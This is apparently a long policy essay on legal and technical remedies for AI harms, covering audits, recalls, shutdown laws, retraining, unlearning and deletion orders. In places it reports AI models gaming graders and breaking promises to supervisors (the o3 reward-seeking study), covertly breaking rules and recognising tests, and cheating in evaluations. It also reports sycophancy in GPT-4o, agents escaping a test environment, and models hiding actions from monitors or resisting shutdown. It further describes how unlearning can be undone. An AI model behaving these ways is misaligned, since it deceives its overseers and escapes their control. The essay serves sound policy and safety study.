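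Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, asked Anthropic for METR's full report. Anthropic refused on 4 December. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard to verify and called this "a trade-off". Byrne (2026) replied the same day under the same title, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December.

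Byrne has the better argument. Anthropic's worry about its competitors is a good reason not to publish the evidence, but a public body that can protect secrets should still be able to see it. Brundage and colleagues recommend publishing summaries and giving full reports to company boards and, in some cases, regulators. A parliamentary committee may not be the best recipient, since it has few technical staff. Britain's AI Security Institute, which already works with Anthropic, could probably check METR's reasoning more thoroughly.

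The assessment measured a speed and had no pass mark. A companion paper, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), came closer to an ordinary audit. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic had written the threshold itself, and METR could not make the company act on the finding.

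In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) criticises that lack of power, among other things. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks. Gyges objects that METR has too few staff, that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has, and that social ties between the two organisations would disqualify a financial auditor. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies.

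Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR refuses payment, which helps it meet this standard. But financial independence does not give an evaluator the authority of a bank supervisor, who can order a bank to hold more capital and whom the bank cannot dismiss.

### Immunity in return for audits

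Some proposals, such as Dean Ball's framework, would protect developers from certain lawsuits if they accepted audits or disclosed more. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in 2025, covers tools for professionals such as doctors and lawyers. A developer that published documents on how its model worked and where it failed would gain immunity from civil claims over errors, unless it had acted recklessly or deliberately done wrong.

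Supporters argue that legal certainty would lead companies to join a voluntary system, and that expert standards are a better guide to careful development than a jury's verdict after an accident. Both arguments are somewhat persuasive while the law on AI is so unsettled.

That certainty would leave victims with less compensation. Suppose a doctor relies on an AI tool that misses a tumour, the patient loses $3 million, and the doctor has $1 million of insurance. If the developer was careless but not reckless, and had published the right documents, the patient could sue only the doctor. The patient might collect $1 million if the doctor was careless too, but would get nothing if the doctor had good reason to trust the tool.

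American patients have already lost claims in a similar way. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court barred the main claims of a man whose balloon catheter had burst during a heart procedure, because the Food and Drug Administration had approved the device before sale. The agency can at least refuse approval, but an AI developer could gain immunity under the RISE Act without anyone having approved its model.

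Immunity also weakens deterrence for any risk the auditor does not examine. A developer with full immunity has a reason to do what the audit requires but no legal reason to do more, even if it knows about a danger the standard does not cover.

Governments can encourage disclosure without taking away victims' claims. American pilots who promptly report an accidental rule violation to a NASA-run system can usually avoid a penalty from the regulator, but the report doesn't stop a passenger from suing. Brundage and colleagues favour legal protection for good-faith auditing and safety research that is narrow enough to avoid a gap in liability. This would protect people who look for faults, but not the company responsible for the faults.

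A company can combine disclosure with payment. In 2001 the University of Michigan's hospitals began telling patients about medical errors and offering compensation when the hospital was at fault. Kachalia, Kaufman and colleagues found in *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program* (2010) that the rate of lawsuits then fell by about two-thirds. Malpractice claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan, so the programme may explain only part of the drop, but disclosing errors evidently did not cause a large increase in lawsuits.

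### Audits in place of limits

A broader criticism is that audits let governments appear to regulate AI without forbidding anything. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the tech industry, argued in *Algorithmic Accountability: Moving Beyond Audits* (2023) that audits can become box-ticking exercises, burden the people algorithms harm and distract from stronger measures.

New York's law fits this criticism well. It required employers to publish their hiring tools' ratios, and few did. The city could instead have banned tools with ratios below 0.8 unless the employer had a good justification.

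The criticism is less convincing as an argument against auditing itself, because the city could not enforce a ban unless somebody measured the ratios. For the most capable models, governments may also need auditors' findings before they can set sensible limits. But they could adopt simple limits now, such as requiring developers to keep hacking tests off the public internet, and send auditors to check compliance.

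### Liability for auditors

A careless auditor can do great harm when people rely on its audits. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone for years, while the German firm TÜV Rheinland certified PIP's quality controls after inspections it had announced in advance. PIP collapsed in 2010 and could not pay the women it had harmed, so thousands of them sued TÜV. In 2021 a Paris appeal court held that TÜV had been negligent.

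Auditor liability gives victims someone else to sue when the first defendant cannot pay, and it gives auditors a reason to look harder. But it could also drive auditors out of business. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court ruled that a lender who had relied on accountants' figures could not sue them for mere carelessness, because the number of people who might rely on an audit has no clear limit. A firm that earned $1 million from auditing a model could not cover a $100 million loss, and a nonprofit such as METR might stop investigating.

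Changing who chooses and pays the auditor may work better. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to hire their own pollution auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in which some factories instead had auditors assigned at random, paid from a central fund and subject to spot checks. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less.

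Brundage and colleagues want disclosure of financial ties, rules to stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and a body that could withdraw a bad auditor's accreditation. Liability could be a useful additional check on firms that sell certificates, if they had to carry insurance and the law capped their share of the damages. The developer should remain liable for the whole loss, so that the cap does not leave victims worse off. Investigators who only publish findings don't certify anything and are harder to replace, so there is less reason to expose them to the same risk.

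### Verdict

An audit or investigation does not compensate victims directly. Victims can learn from the findings that they have a claim and get evidence they could not gather themselves, but only if they can see and use those findings. Victims could end up with less than before if the developer received immunity in return.

Audits strengthen deterrence when they make a penalty more likely. New York's audits barely did this, because the city rarely checked and employers who posted no audit results faced little risk of a penalty. Companies can also limit what an auditor exposes by choosing the auditor's questions and redacting the answers.

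Audits and incident investigations help most with correction, since a good auditor or investigator can show a company what to fix. Someone with authority still has to make sure the company fixes it, and neither METR nor Redwood Research had that authority in 2026.

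## Recalls, shutdown orders and injunctions

Regulators and courts often have the authority over companies that METR and Redwood Research lacked at OpenAI. A regulator or court can make a company fix a product, take it off the market or change how the company works. Driverless cars offer the best evidence of how such orders and recalls might work for AI, because their makers have been recalling them for years.

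### How a recall works

An American car recall starts when drivers complain to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) or the manufacturer notices a defect. NHTSA can investigate and order a recall, which the manufacturer can fight in court, but most manufacturers decide to recall before NHTSA orders them to. They then have five working days to tell NHTSA about the defect. They must notify owners and either repair the cars for free, replace them, or refund the price minus depreciation. They also send NHTSA quarterly figures on how many cars they have repaired. If the repair doesn't seem to work, NHTSA can open another investigation.

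A car recall depends on owners bringing their cars in. Roughly a quarter or more of recalled American cars never get repaired, because the owner misses the letter, sells the car or doesn't bother.

A software recall can reach every copy when the company controls them all. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, owns its cars and can update them all remotely within days. ChatGPT is even easier to update because it runs on computers that OpenAI controls. But a 100% completion rate shows only that every car has the update, and it is harder to tell whether the update works.

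### Waymo and the school buses

In August 2025 Waymo released software that changed how its cars predicted the behaviour of other road users. Some cars then stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights, calculated that they might be in its way, and drove on while the lights were still flashing. The first known case was on 22 September. Waymo found the cause in October and updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November, according to the *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) it filed with NHTSA. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

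Waymo decided to conduct a recall on 2 December, two weeks after the last car received its update. The recall therefore repaired no cars, but it put the cause, the dates and the fix on the public record, where NHTSA could check them.

On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation covering 2,895 vehicles into whether the fix had worked. Most of the incidents under investigation had happened after Waymo said the update was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Schools in Austin had recorded 19 violations, and schools in Atlanta had recorded six.

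The harm recurred, but perhaps not always because of the same fault. On 12 January 2026 a Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a bus that was loading children. It then sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker wrongly answered "No" and the car drove past, according to a preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). In that case the software fix may have worked as intended. Waymo also needed to correct its organisation, perhaps by training remote workers better or by making the car wait in uncertain cases.

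Waymo says it has received no school bus citation since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). This is mildly encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and police don't see every violation.

In a letter that The Robot Report describes, Austin's school district had asked Waymo to stop operating while school buses were loading and unloading. Waymo announced its recall instead of taking this simpler step. The car in the January incident passed the bus at about 7:55 a.m., so the pause the district wanted would have prevented it.

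### Restricting a product before repairing it

Waymo has accepted restrictions for other faults. On 20 April 2026, one of its cars slowed but still drove into floodwater on a 40 mph road. The same day, Waymo stopped its cars from driving at times and places where faster roads had a high risk of flooding. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) shows that the recall covered 3,791 vehicles and that Waymo was still developing a final repair in May.

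Restrictions can also end too early. In April several Waymo cars drove past closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars responded to closures. Then, on 18 May, seven cars drove between cones into closed freeway lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo restricted freeway driving again and recalled 3,871 vehicles. It began updating the software on 16 June and resumed freeway trips on 25 June, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The first correction was too narrow, as was Anthropic's pause on cyber tests, which left its form-filling tests running.

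### The withdrawal of Cruise

Cruise, a driverless taxi company owned mostly by General Motors, fared much worse. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise stopped driverless trips nationwide two days later. In November it recalled 950 cars to change the software that had made the car pull over after the crash.

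That repair took weeks but did not restore regulators' trust. Cruise's chief executive resigned, the company cut about a quarter of its staff, and in December 2024 General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis after spending more than $10 billion.

California could act quickly because Cruise needed a permit. The department only had to decide that the cars were unsafe, and Cruise then had to show that it had fixed them. General AI models need no such permit in the United States, so a regulator that wanted a model withdrawn would first need a law that let it act.

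### Powers over general AI models

Since 2 August 2026, the EU AI Act has allowed the European Commission to ask the developer of a general-purpose model to fix a breach, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can fine a developer that refuses. Developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with their underlying duties.

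The Act also requires the provider of a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, to correct, withdraw, disable or recall it immediately, without being asked, if the provider has reason to think it breaks the rules. The Commission's proposed postponement would delay this duty until as late as 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

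In *AI is already too powerful*, Representative Ted Lieu (2026) writes that the US Commerce Department issued an export control directive on 12 June 2026 that led to Anthropic's two most powerful models going offline. He says officials thought the models' safeguards were too weak to prevent catastrophic cyber incidents. He objects that the department had no defined thresholds and no option between doing nothing and a shutdown.

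A Senate draft would let the government block a model before release. Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, reports that it would also create a duty to design the most advanced models to prevent catastrophic risks, and that companies could challenge a block in federal court. The draft would stop states from enforcing their own laws on some of these risks. The negotiators had published no text by mid-September (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Two weeks later the talks had stalled, and Senator Ted Cruz said in an interview that any committee vote would have to wait until after the November election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

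### The AI Kill Switch Act

Lieu's own bill, with Representative Nathaniel Moran, deals with models already in use. It covers models that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop, if the company offers them to others and earned at least $500 million from them the year before. The company would have to be able to stop a model, cut off particular users and shut the model down.

U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) sets out the procedure:

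1. The company reports a covered incident to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days of learning about it.
2. The secretary, after consulting the Commerce Department and the intelligence director, can order a proportionate response, up to a shutdown.
3. The company preserves the model and its records, warns users where practicable and confirms that it has obeyed.
4. The department checks by audit, inspection or other forensic review.

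The company can ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order stays in force meanwhile. It can also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days.

The secretary can issue an order only after a covered incident has occurred, but the incident need not hurt anyone. The definition includes a model hiding its actions from a monitor or interfering with a shutdown. Other unintended conduct counts if it kills at least ten people or causes $100 million of damage.

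The bill might not have covered the Hugging Face intrusion that prompted it. It excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI had not released the main model involved, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out. The department could reply that the test stopped being structured once the agents escaped, and that GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a smaller part, was already on sale. Congress could settle this by limiting the exception to agents that stay inside their test environment.

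Under the bill, a company that defies a shutdown order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day. OpenAI's revenue was running at about $55 million a day in January 2026, so a company of that size might lose more by shutting down than by paying the penalty. The bill also lets the attorney general go to court, where a judge could impose harsher sanctions.

The bill, H.R. 9917, was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends on 3 January 2027. If it doesn't, the bill will expire and he will have to reintroduce it.

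### Injunctions and court supervision

A court can issue an injunction even against a company that no regulator oversees. If the company disobeys, the judge can hold it in contempt and fine it until it complies.

Victims often struggle to get an injunction. In *City of Los Angeles v. Lyons* (1983), the Supreme Court held that a man whom police had choked could not seek one against chokeholds, because he could not show that they were likely to choke him again. In federal court, the tenant whose rent an agent took twice could ask for an order only if the agent was likely to take her money again. State attorneys general can avoid this problem when they sue under state law, as California has done in asking for an injunction against OpenAI.

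A judge must also specify what the company has to do. In *Remedies for Robots* (2019), Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey explain why this is hard for AI. A company cannot guarantee that it will comply with an order never to hit a pedestrian, and an order to make a particular change to the code may have effects that no judge or engineer foresees. They describe a drone that engineers were training to fly to the centre of a circle. Whenever it strayed outside, someone switched it off and carried it back in. The drone learned to leave the circle when it was far from the centre, because this was the quickest way back.

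Orders aimed at the organisation are easier to write. A judge can require a company to keep its hacking tests offline, staff its monitoring team at night or report every escape within a day. American courts developed this kind of long-running supervision while desegregating schools and have since used it on prisons, police forces and companies.

The Microsoft antitrust case is a useful precedent for AI because it also involved software. Under a 2002 judgment, a committee of three technical experts checked whether Microsoft was sharing what rivals needed to make their programs work with Windows. Microsoft paid the experts and gave them access to its source code. Courts can therefore supervise complicated software if they have enough technical help, but the supervision lasted until 2011, and AI can change a great deal in nine years.

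A 2012 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission required Facebook to get an outside assessment of its privacy controls every two years. The accounting firm PwC found the controls effective for the two years to February 2017, although Cambridge Analytica had by then obtained data on millions of users. Facebook hired and paid PwC, much as Gujarat's factories had hired their own pollution auditors. A court supervising an AI developer would therefore do better to choose the monitor itself.

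### When the regulator doesn't know the repair

Regulators, like judges, may have to assess repairs that they don't understand. NHTSA sensibly leaves Waymo to design its own repairs, because the company knows far more about its software than the agency does. When Waymo filed its flood recall without a final remedy, NHTSA told it to supply a description of one.

A regulator can partly avoid the problem by specifying a result. It could require Waymo to show in thousands of varied tests that its cars wait for school buses, let the company decide how, and keep the restriction in place until the company passes. This works well when the harm is easy to describe, as with school buses, but less well when the regulator wants a model never to deceive its overseers, because a model might behave honestly only in the tests.

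### Copies that nobody can recall

Recalls, shutdown orders and injunctions don't work well for open-weight models. The AI Kill Switch Act covers companies that offer a model through a hosted service or something similar, so it might not cover a company that only published weights. Homeland Security would have to consider how companies release weights when it updated the definitions, but even a clear rule could not give the developer control over copies on other people's computers.

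In 2022 Hugging Face cut off access to GPT-4chan, a model trained on abusive posts from the forum 4chan. By then people had downloaded it more than a thousand times. Even after people have downloaded a model, a regulator could ask hosting sites to remove it and cloud companies to stop running it, which would make it harder to find and use.

How much a recall helps depends on who has the copies. If an open-weight booking agent deletes hospital appointments by accident, most hospitals will install the repaired version as soon as they hear about it, so a recall that reaches 95% of copies prevents about 95% of the harm. If the danger is that the model can help someone build a bioweapon, the harm would come from people who ignore the recall, and one surviving copy may be enough. For dangers like that, governments would have to act before release, as the Senate draft would allow.

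### Users who depend on a service

Withdrawing a model also harms people who did nothing wrong. When Italy's data protection authority acted against ChatGPT in 2023, OpenAI blocked Italian users from 31 March until 28 April. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky, 2023) compared programmers in Italy with those elsewhere in Europe. The Italian programmers' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered, and more people in Italy used tools to get around the block.

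The order achieved some correction. OpenAI added an age check, clearer privacy notices and a way to object to the use of personal data for training. A regulator could easily list and verify these changes.

Shutting down a model would be much more disruptive now that companies run agents all day. If a hospital's booking system depends on one model, an overnight shutdown could delay more scans than the fault itself. To limit such disruption, Lieu and Moran's bill directs the department to consider slower responses, switching off single capabilities, and moving users to a backup or an earlier version.

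Lemley and Casey also worry about safety, because a driverless car that sometimes causes crashes may still be safer than the human driver who would replace it. According to the company's own figures, Waymo cars have 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers do. Human drivers aren't a perfect alternative. Five other vehicles passed the bus in Austin on the same morning that the Waymo car did.

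### What a recall costs and whom it pays

A recall is a stronger deterrent when it costs the company more. General Motors estimated that replacing faulty batteries in about 142,000 Chevrolet Bolts would cost around $2 billion, or $14,000 per car, and the battery supplier, LG, agreed to pay most of it. By contrast, Waymo's school bus update required no new parts, dealers or letters to owners.

A company that has to withdraw a model loses revenue. At OpenAI's January 2026 revenue rate, two weeks without sales would cost it about $770 million, compared with the $44 million penalty California might win. But a threat this large deters companies only if they believe the government would carry it out. A full shutdown becomes less believable as more hospitals and banks depend on the model, which is another reason to have more limited options.

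Expensive recalls also give companies a reason to hide defects, though Cruise's downfall shows the risk of doing so. California suspended the company's permits partly for misrepresenting safety information.

Refunds compensate only customers, and usually only for the price of the product. If the tenant's landlord paid $20 a month for the rent-collecting agent, a refund would give the landlord $20 and the tenant nothing. Waymo left the reimbursement section of its school bus recall filing blank because it owned every car. The woman the Cruise car dragged reportedly received $8 million to $12 million, but from a settlement rather than the recall.

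### Verdict

Recalls, shutdown orders and injunctions do little to compensate victims. Refunds go to buyers, and the people AI agents harm are often strangers who did not buy the product.

Recalls, shutdown orders and injunctions deter more when they cost the developer more. A remote update often costs too little to make a developer more careful, but losing a permit or shutting down for a long time can threaten the whole business.

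Recalls, shutdown orders and injunctions serve correction best, because they can force a company to change or remove a system. They work most reliably when the company controls every copy and an independent party keeps checking the system after the repair. They cannot retrieve copies of an open-weight model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

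## Retraining, unlearning and deleting models

A recall can take a faulty model out of use, but someone still has to repair it. This is harder than repairing ordinary software, where a programmer can usually find the lines of code behind a fault and rewrite them. A language model's behaviour depends on billions of weights set during training. Engineers can rarely tell which weights make a booking agent delete appointments, so they change the model indirectly and check whether the fault has gone.

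### Ways to change a model

A developer that finds a fault has five main options. The costs and times here are rough figures for a leading model.

| Method | Cost | Speed | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| New instructions or filters | Low | Minutes to days | The model itself, fault included |
| Restoring an earlier version | Low, apart from lost improvements | Hours to days | Any faults the earlier version had |
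| Retraining | Thousands to millions of dollars | Days to weeks | Most of what the model learned before |
| Unlearning | Similar to retraining | Days to weeks | Often, hidden traces of the knowledge |
| Training again from the start | Often over $100 million | Months | Any cause the developer failed to find |

The first option leaves the model itself unchanged. A developer can rewrite the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation) or add a filter (a separate program that checks the model's inputs or outputs). For the agent that took a tenant's rent twice, a filter could block any second withdrawal in the same month. This would probably be a better repair than retraining, because it would work whatever the model did. But it would stop a tenant from paying off arrears. Filters also suit only faults that a simple rule can describe, and no simple rule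 can catch every misleading answer.

Retraining means training a model further to change how it behaves. The developer can train the model on examples of good responses, or use rewards, where a grader scores the model's attempts and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader may be a person, a program or another model.

Unlearning is an attempt to remove particular data, knowledge or behaviour from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. Typically the developer trains the model to do badly on the unwanted material, such as instructions for growing a pathogen, while trying to preserve its other abilities.

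Retraining a model from scratch is the surest way to remove the influence of particular data, if the developer can find all of that data. It is also very expensive. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million to train.

### Whether unlearning lasts

Recent research suggests that unlearning often hides knowledge without removing it. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025), Che, Casper and colleagues found that they could undo leading unlearning methods within 16 steps of further training, compared with the many thousands of steps in a full training run.

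Unlearned knowledge can come back by accident. People often compress a model by rounding its weights so that it runs on cheaper computers. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested how rounding affects unlearning in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2025), using unlearning methods designed to preserve a model's other abilities. Before rounding, the models kept about 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to have lost. After heavy rounding, the figure rose to 83%, because unlearning had changed the weights so little that rounding reversed much of the change.

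More thorough unlearning methods need more computing power. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), Lee, Foote and colleagues copied an unlearned model, added random noise to the copy's weights, and trained the copy to imitate the unlearned model. On small test tasks, the result resisted attempts to restore the removed knowledge as well as a model trained from the start without the unwanted data did, and it took 60% to 80% as much computing power to produce. If the same ratio held for a model that cost $100 million to train, the repair would cost at least $60 million.

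*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) got good results by filtering text on biological threats out of the training data. The resulting models withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on such text. But filtering happens before training, so it cannot repair a model that people already use.

These weaknesses matter most for open-weight models, because anyone can download a copy and retrain it or round its weights. A developer that runs a model only on its own computers can mostly prevent this, although some developers let customers train a model further for a fee.

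### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI used the two fastest methods in April 2025, after an update made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, noticeably sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

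OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday something was clearly wrong, and late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Training had caused the fault. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with several other changes. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but together they seem to have weakened the reward that had kept sycophancy in check. The update did well on the company's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. It then promised to add such tests and to let faults of this kind block a release.

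The rollback removed the update but left a good deal of sycophancy. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* of August 2025 reported that the latest GPT-4o gave sycophantic answers to 14.5% of prompts designed to provoke them, compared with 5.2% for its replacement. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide on 11 April 2025, allege in a lawsuit that GPT-4o encouraged him. He died two weeks before the faulty update, so their claim concerns earlier versions like the one OpenAI restored. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026.

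### Testing a repair

Before and after the repair, a developer should measure how often the fault occurs in situations unlike those it used to make the repair.

Suppose a hospital's AI booking agent deletes the wrong appointment in 5% of cases where two patients share a name. The developer retrains it on such cases, and its error rate on tests of them falls to 0.1%. The developer then tests it in new situations, such as when a patient has changed her surname or her son is booking for her. The error rate in these situations was also 5% before retraining, but has fallen only to 3%.

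The repair has removed 98% of the fault on the familiar tests and 40% on the new ones. If hospitals send the agent 10,000 awkward bookings a month, and a fifth of them resemble the familiar tests, wrong deletions fall from 500 a month to 242. A developer that looked only at the familiar tests would have expected them to fall to 10.

The developer also needs enough new cases. If the repair really cut the rate of wrong deletions from 5% to 3%, the developer would expect about ten in 200 cases before the repair and six in 200 after it, a difference that chance could easily produce. To have an 80% chance of detecting that fall, it would need about 1,500 cases before the repair and another 1,500 after it. Ideally an outside examiner would write the new cases, because the engineers who made the repair may test only what they thought of while making it.

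Retraining can also create new faults. The booking agent might become so cautious that it stopped cancelling appointments at all, which would prevent other patients from booking slots that nobody was using. Other faults may appear in behaviour that the retraining wasn't meant to change. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes experiments in which contaminating 1% to 5% of a model's training data was enough to make the model dishonest in unrelated areas. After a repair, a developer should therefore also rerun its older tests, including those that seem unrelated to the fault.

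### Models that learn to please the grader

Even new tests can mislead if a model does whatever it predicts the grader will reward. Ordinary tests cannot expose such a model, because it behaves as the developer wants whenever the grader rewards that behavior. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to distinguish it from a model that does what the developer wants regardless of what the grader rewards, described in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*.

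Researchers from the safety organisation Apollo Research and OpenAI took an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that included no safety training. They trained one copy of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, which said that the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty. They trained a second copy on documents that said the reverse. They then gave each copy coding tasks that it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

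| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Training had made the model much more responsive to what it believed the grader wanted. The team saw a similar trend in trivial coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, though its strength varied across sets of tests.

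Suppose a developer penalises broken promises in training and sees the rate fall to 0.1%. The model may have become more honest, or it may have learned that graders dislike broken promises, in which case it could go on breaking them when it doesn't expect to be graded. The developer cannot tell which from test scores alone. Højmark and colleagues point out that adding more varied situations to the training may not solve the problem, because a model that predicts its graders correctly will score well on those too.

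These versions of o3 had no safety training, so a finished product would probably do better. But safety training is also retraining that graders judge. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues trained o3 not to break rules covertly, and the rate at which it did so fell from 13% to 0.4%, even on tests unlike those used in training. However, they also found that the trained model recognised tests more often, and that this explained part of the improvement.

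One response is to measure the fault in real use, where a model has less reason to expect a grader. The property-software company could count double withdrawals in its agent's logs for the three months before a repair and the three months after. A developer could repeat the Højmark experiment on a repaired model. If the fault returned when a copy of the model learned that graders rewarded it, the repair had probably changed only what the model expected graders to want.

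### A public measure

Customers and regulators rarely see a developer's tests in full, so they need measurements from outsiders. Britain's AI Security Institute publishes estimates of how often AI models cheat in its evaluations. The institute counts a model as cheating if the model goes outside the scope of its task or does something the rules explicitly forbid. It does not prompt any model to cheat.

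If an outside body ran the same tests on each new version of a model and published the results, customers could check a developer's claim to have reduced cheating. A high cheating rate would also give them a reason to choose another model, which might deter developers from releasing models that cheat often. But a developer that knows the tests can train on them, and a falling rate would then be weaker evidence that the model cheats less. The testers could limit this by keeping some tests secret and replacing them regularly.

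The results also depend on who or what decides that a model has cheated. UK AISI uses a language model to check the records of each tested model's reasoning and actions for cheating. Because this monitor may miss some cases, UK AISI treats its results as minimum estimates. If the testers improved the monitor between two measurements, a successful repair could look like a failure.

### Orders to delete a model

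The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has sometimes ordered companies to delete a model. Lawyers call this algorithmic disgorgement, after the legal term for surrendering profits from a wrong. *The Deletion Remedy* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) dates the first such order to 2019, against Cambridge Analytica, which had built advertising models from Facebook users' data and had already gone out of business by the time of the order.

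Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, used its customers' photos to train face recognition software. The FTC alleged that it had misled customers about this and had kept photos after people closed their accounts. In 2021 the FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* gave the company 30 days to delete those photos and 90 days to delete any model developed "in whole or in part" with users' biometric information. The company had to confirm the deletions under penalty of perjury, but it did not have to pay its users.

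The next year WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, settled a case over a weight-loss app for children as young as eight. The FTC required the company to delete the data it had collected from children under 13 without their parents' permission, along with any algorithms built on that data. The company also had to pay a $1.5 million penalty, which went to the government rather than to the families.

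The FTC objected to how the pharmacy chain Rite Aid had used its face recognition system. Between 2012 and 2020, the system wrongly matched customers with suspected shoplifters thousands of times. Staff followed, searched or publicly accused some of these customers, according to the FTC. Under the 2023 settlement, Rite Aid had to delete the images and any algorithms developed from them, and tell other companies that held either to do the same. It also had to stop using face recognition for surveillance for five years, but it did not have to pay the customers.

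The legal scholar Christina Lee argues that the Rite Aid order was closer to a product recall than to disgorgement, because it was meant to stop a harmful system, regardless of where the data came from. Frazier and Lee (2026), in *Scaling Laws*, discuss retraining and unlearning among the alternatives to deletion.

The FTC now seems reluctant to order deletion. In March 2026 one of its commissioners, Mark Meador, said that deletions "are viewed as the more extreme measures", though he ruled nothing out (Hughes and Whitford, *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*, 2026). The same day, the FTC announced a settlement with the dating site OkCupid, which had given users' photos to the AI company Clarifai in 2014. The settlement required neither payment nor deletion. In April Clarifai, which the FTC had not accused of wrongdoing, said it had deleted 3 million photos and the models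 trained on them (Reuters, *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny*, 2026).

### What deletion achieves

Deletion mainly takes away what a company gained by breaking the law. Everalbum could train a new model on lawfully obtained photos, and the new model would recognise faces just as well. The company, by then called Paravision, said it had released such a model in September 2020, before the FTC announced the settlement.

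Deleting a model corrects one kind of harm, the exposure of personal information. Wilf-Townsend explains that models can reproduce names, addresses and other parts of their training data, so deleting only the data may leave people exposed. But a company that deletes a model can collect the next set of data just as carelessly. Everalbum's order also required the company to get users' clear consent before training face recognition on their photos, which was more likely than deletion to prevent a repeat.

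How much a deletion order deters a company depends on the cost of replacing the model. Suppose a model earns $2 million a year for 12 years, and the company could then replace it for $1 million. A deletion order at that point would cost the company $1 million and let it keep the $24 million it had earned. Clarifai held the OkCupid photos for about 12 years, although it has not said how long it used the models.

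For a leading AI developer, the threat of deletion could be far too large. The FTC's usual wording covers any model trained even partly on unlawful data, so a few illegally collected photos among billions could force a developer to delete a model that cost $100 million. Wilf-Townsend calls this a "no bad bytes" rule and worries that people with small claims could use it to extract huge settlements. The New York Times, for example, has asked a court to destroy OpenAI's models that incorporate its articles. No court had ruled on the remedy when he wrote. He wants judges to consider how much the data contributed to the model, how blameworthy the company was, who else deletion would harm and whether a narrower remedy would work.

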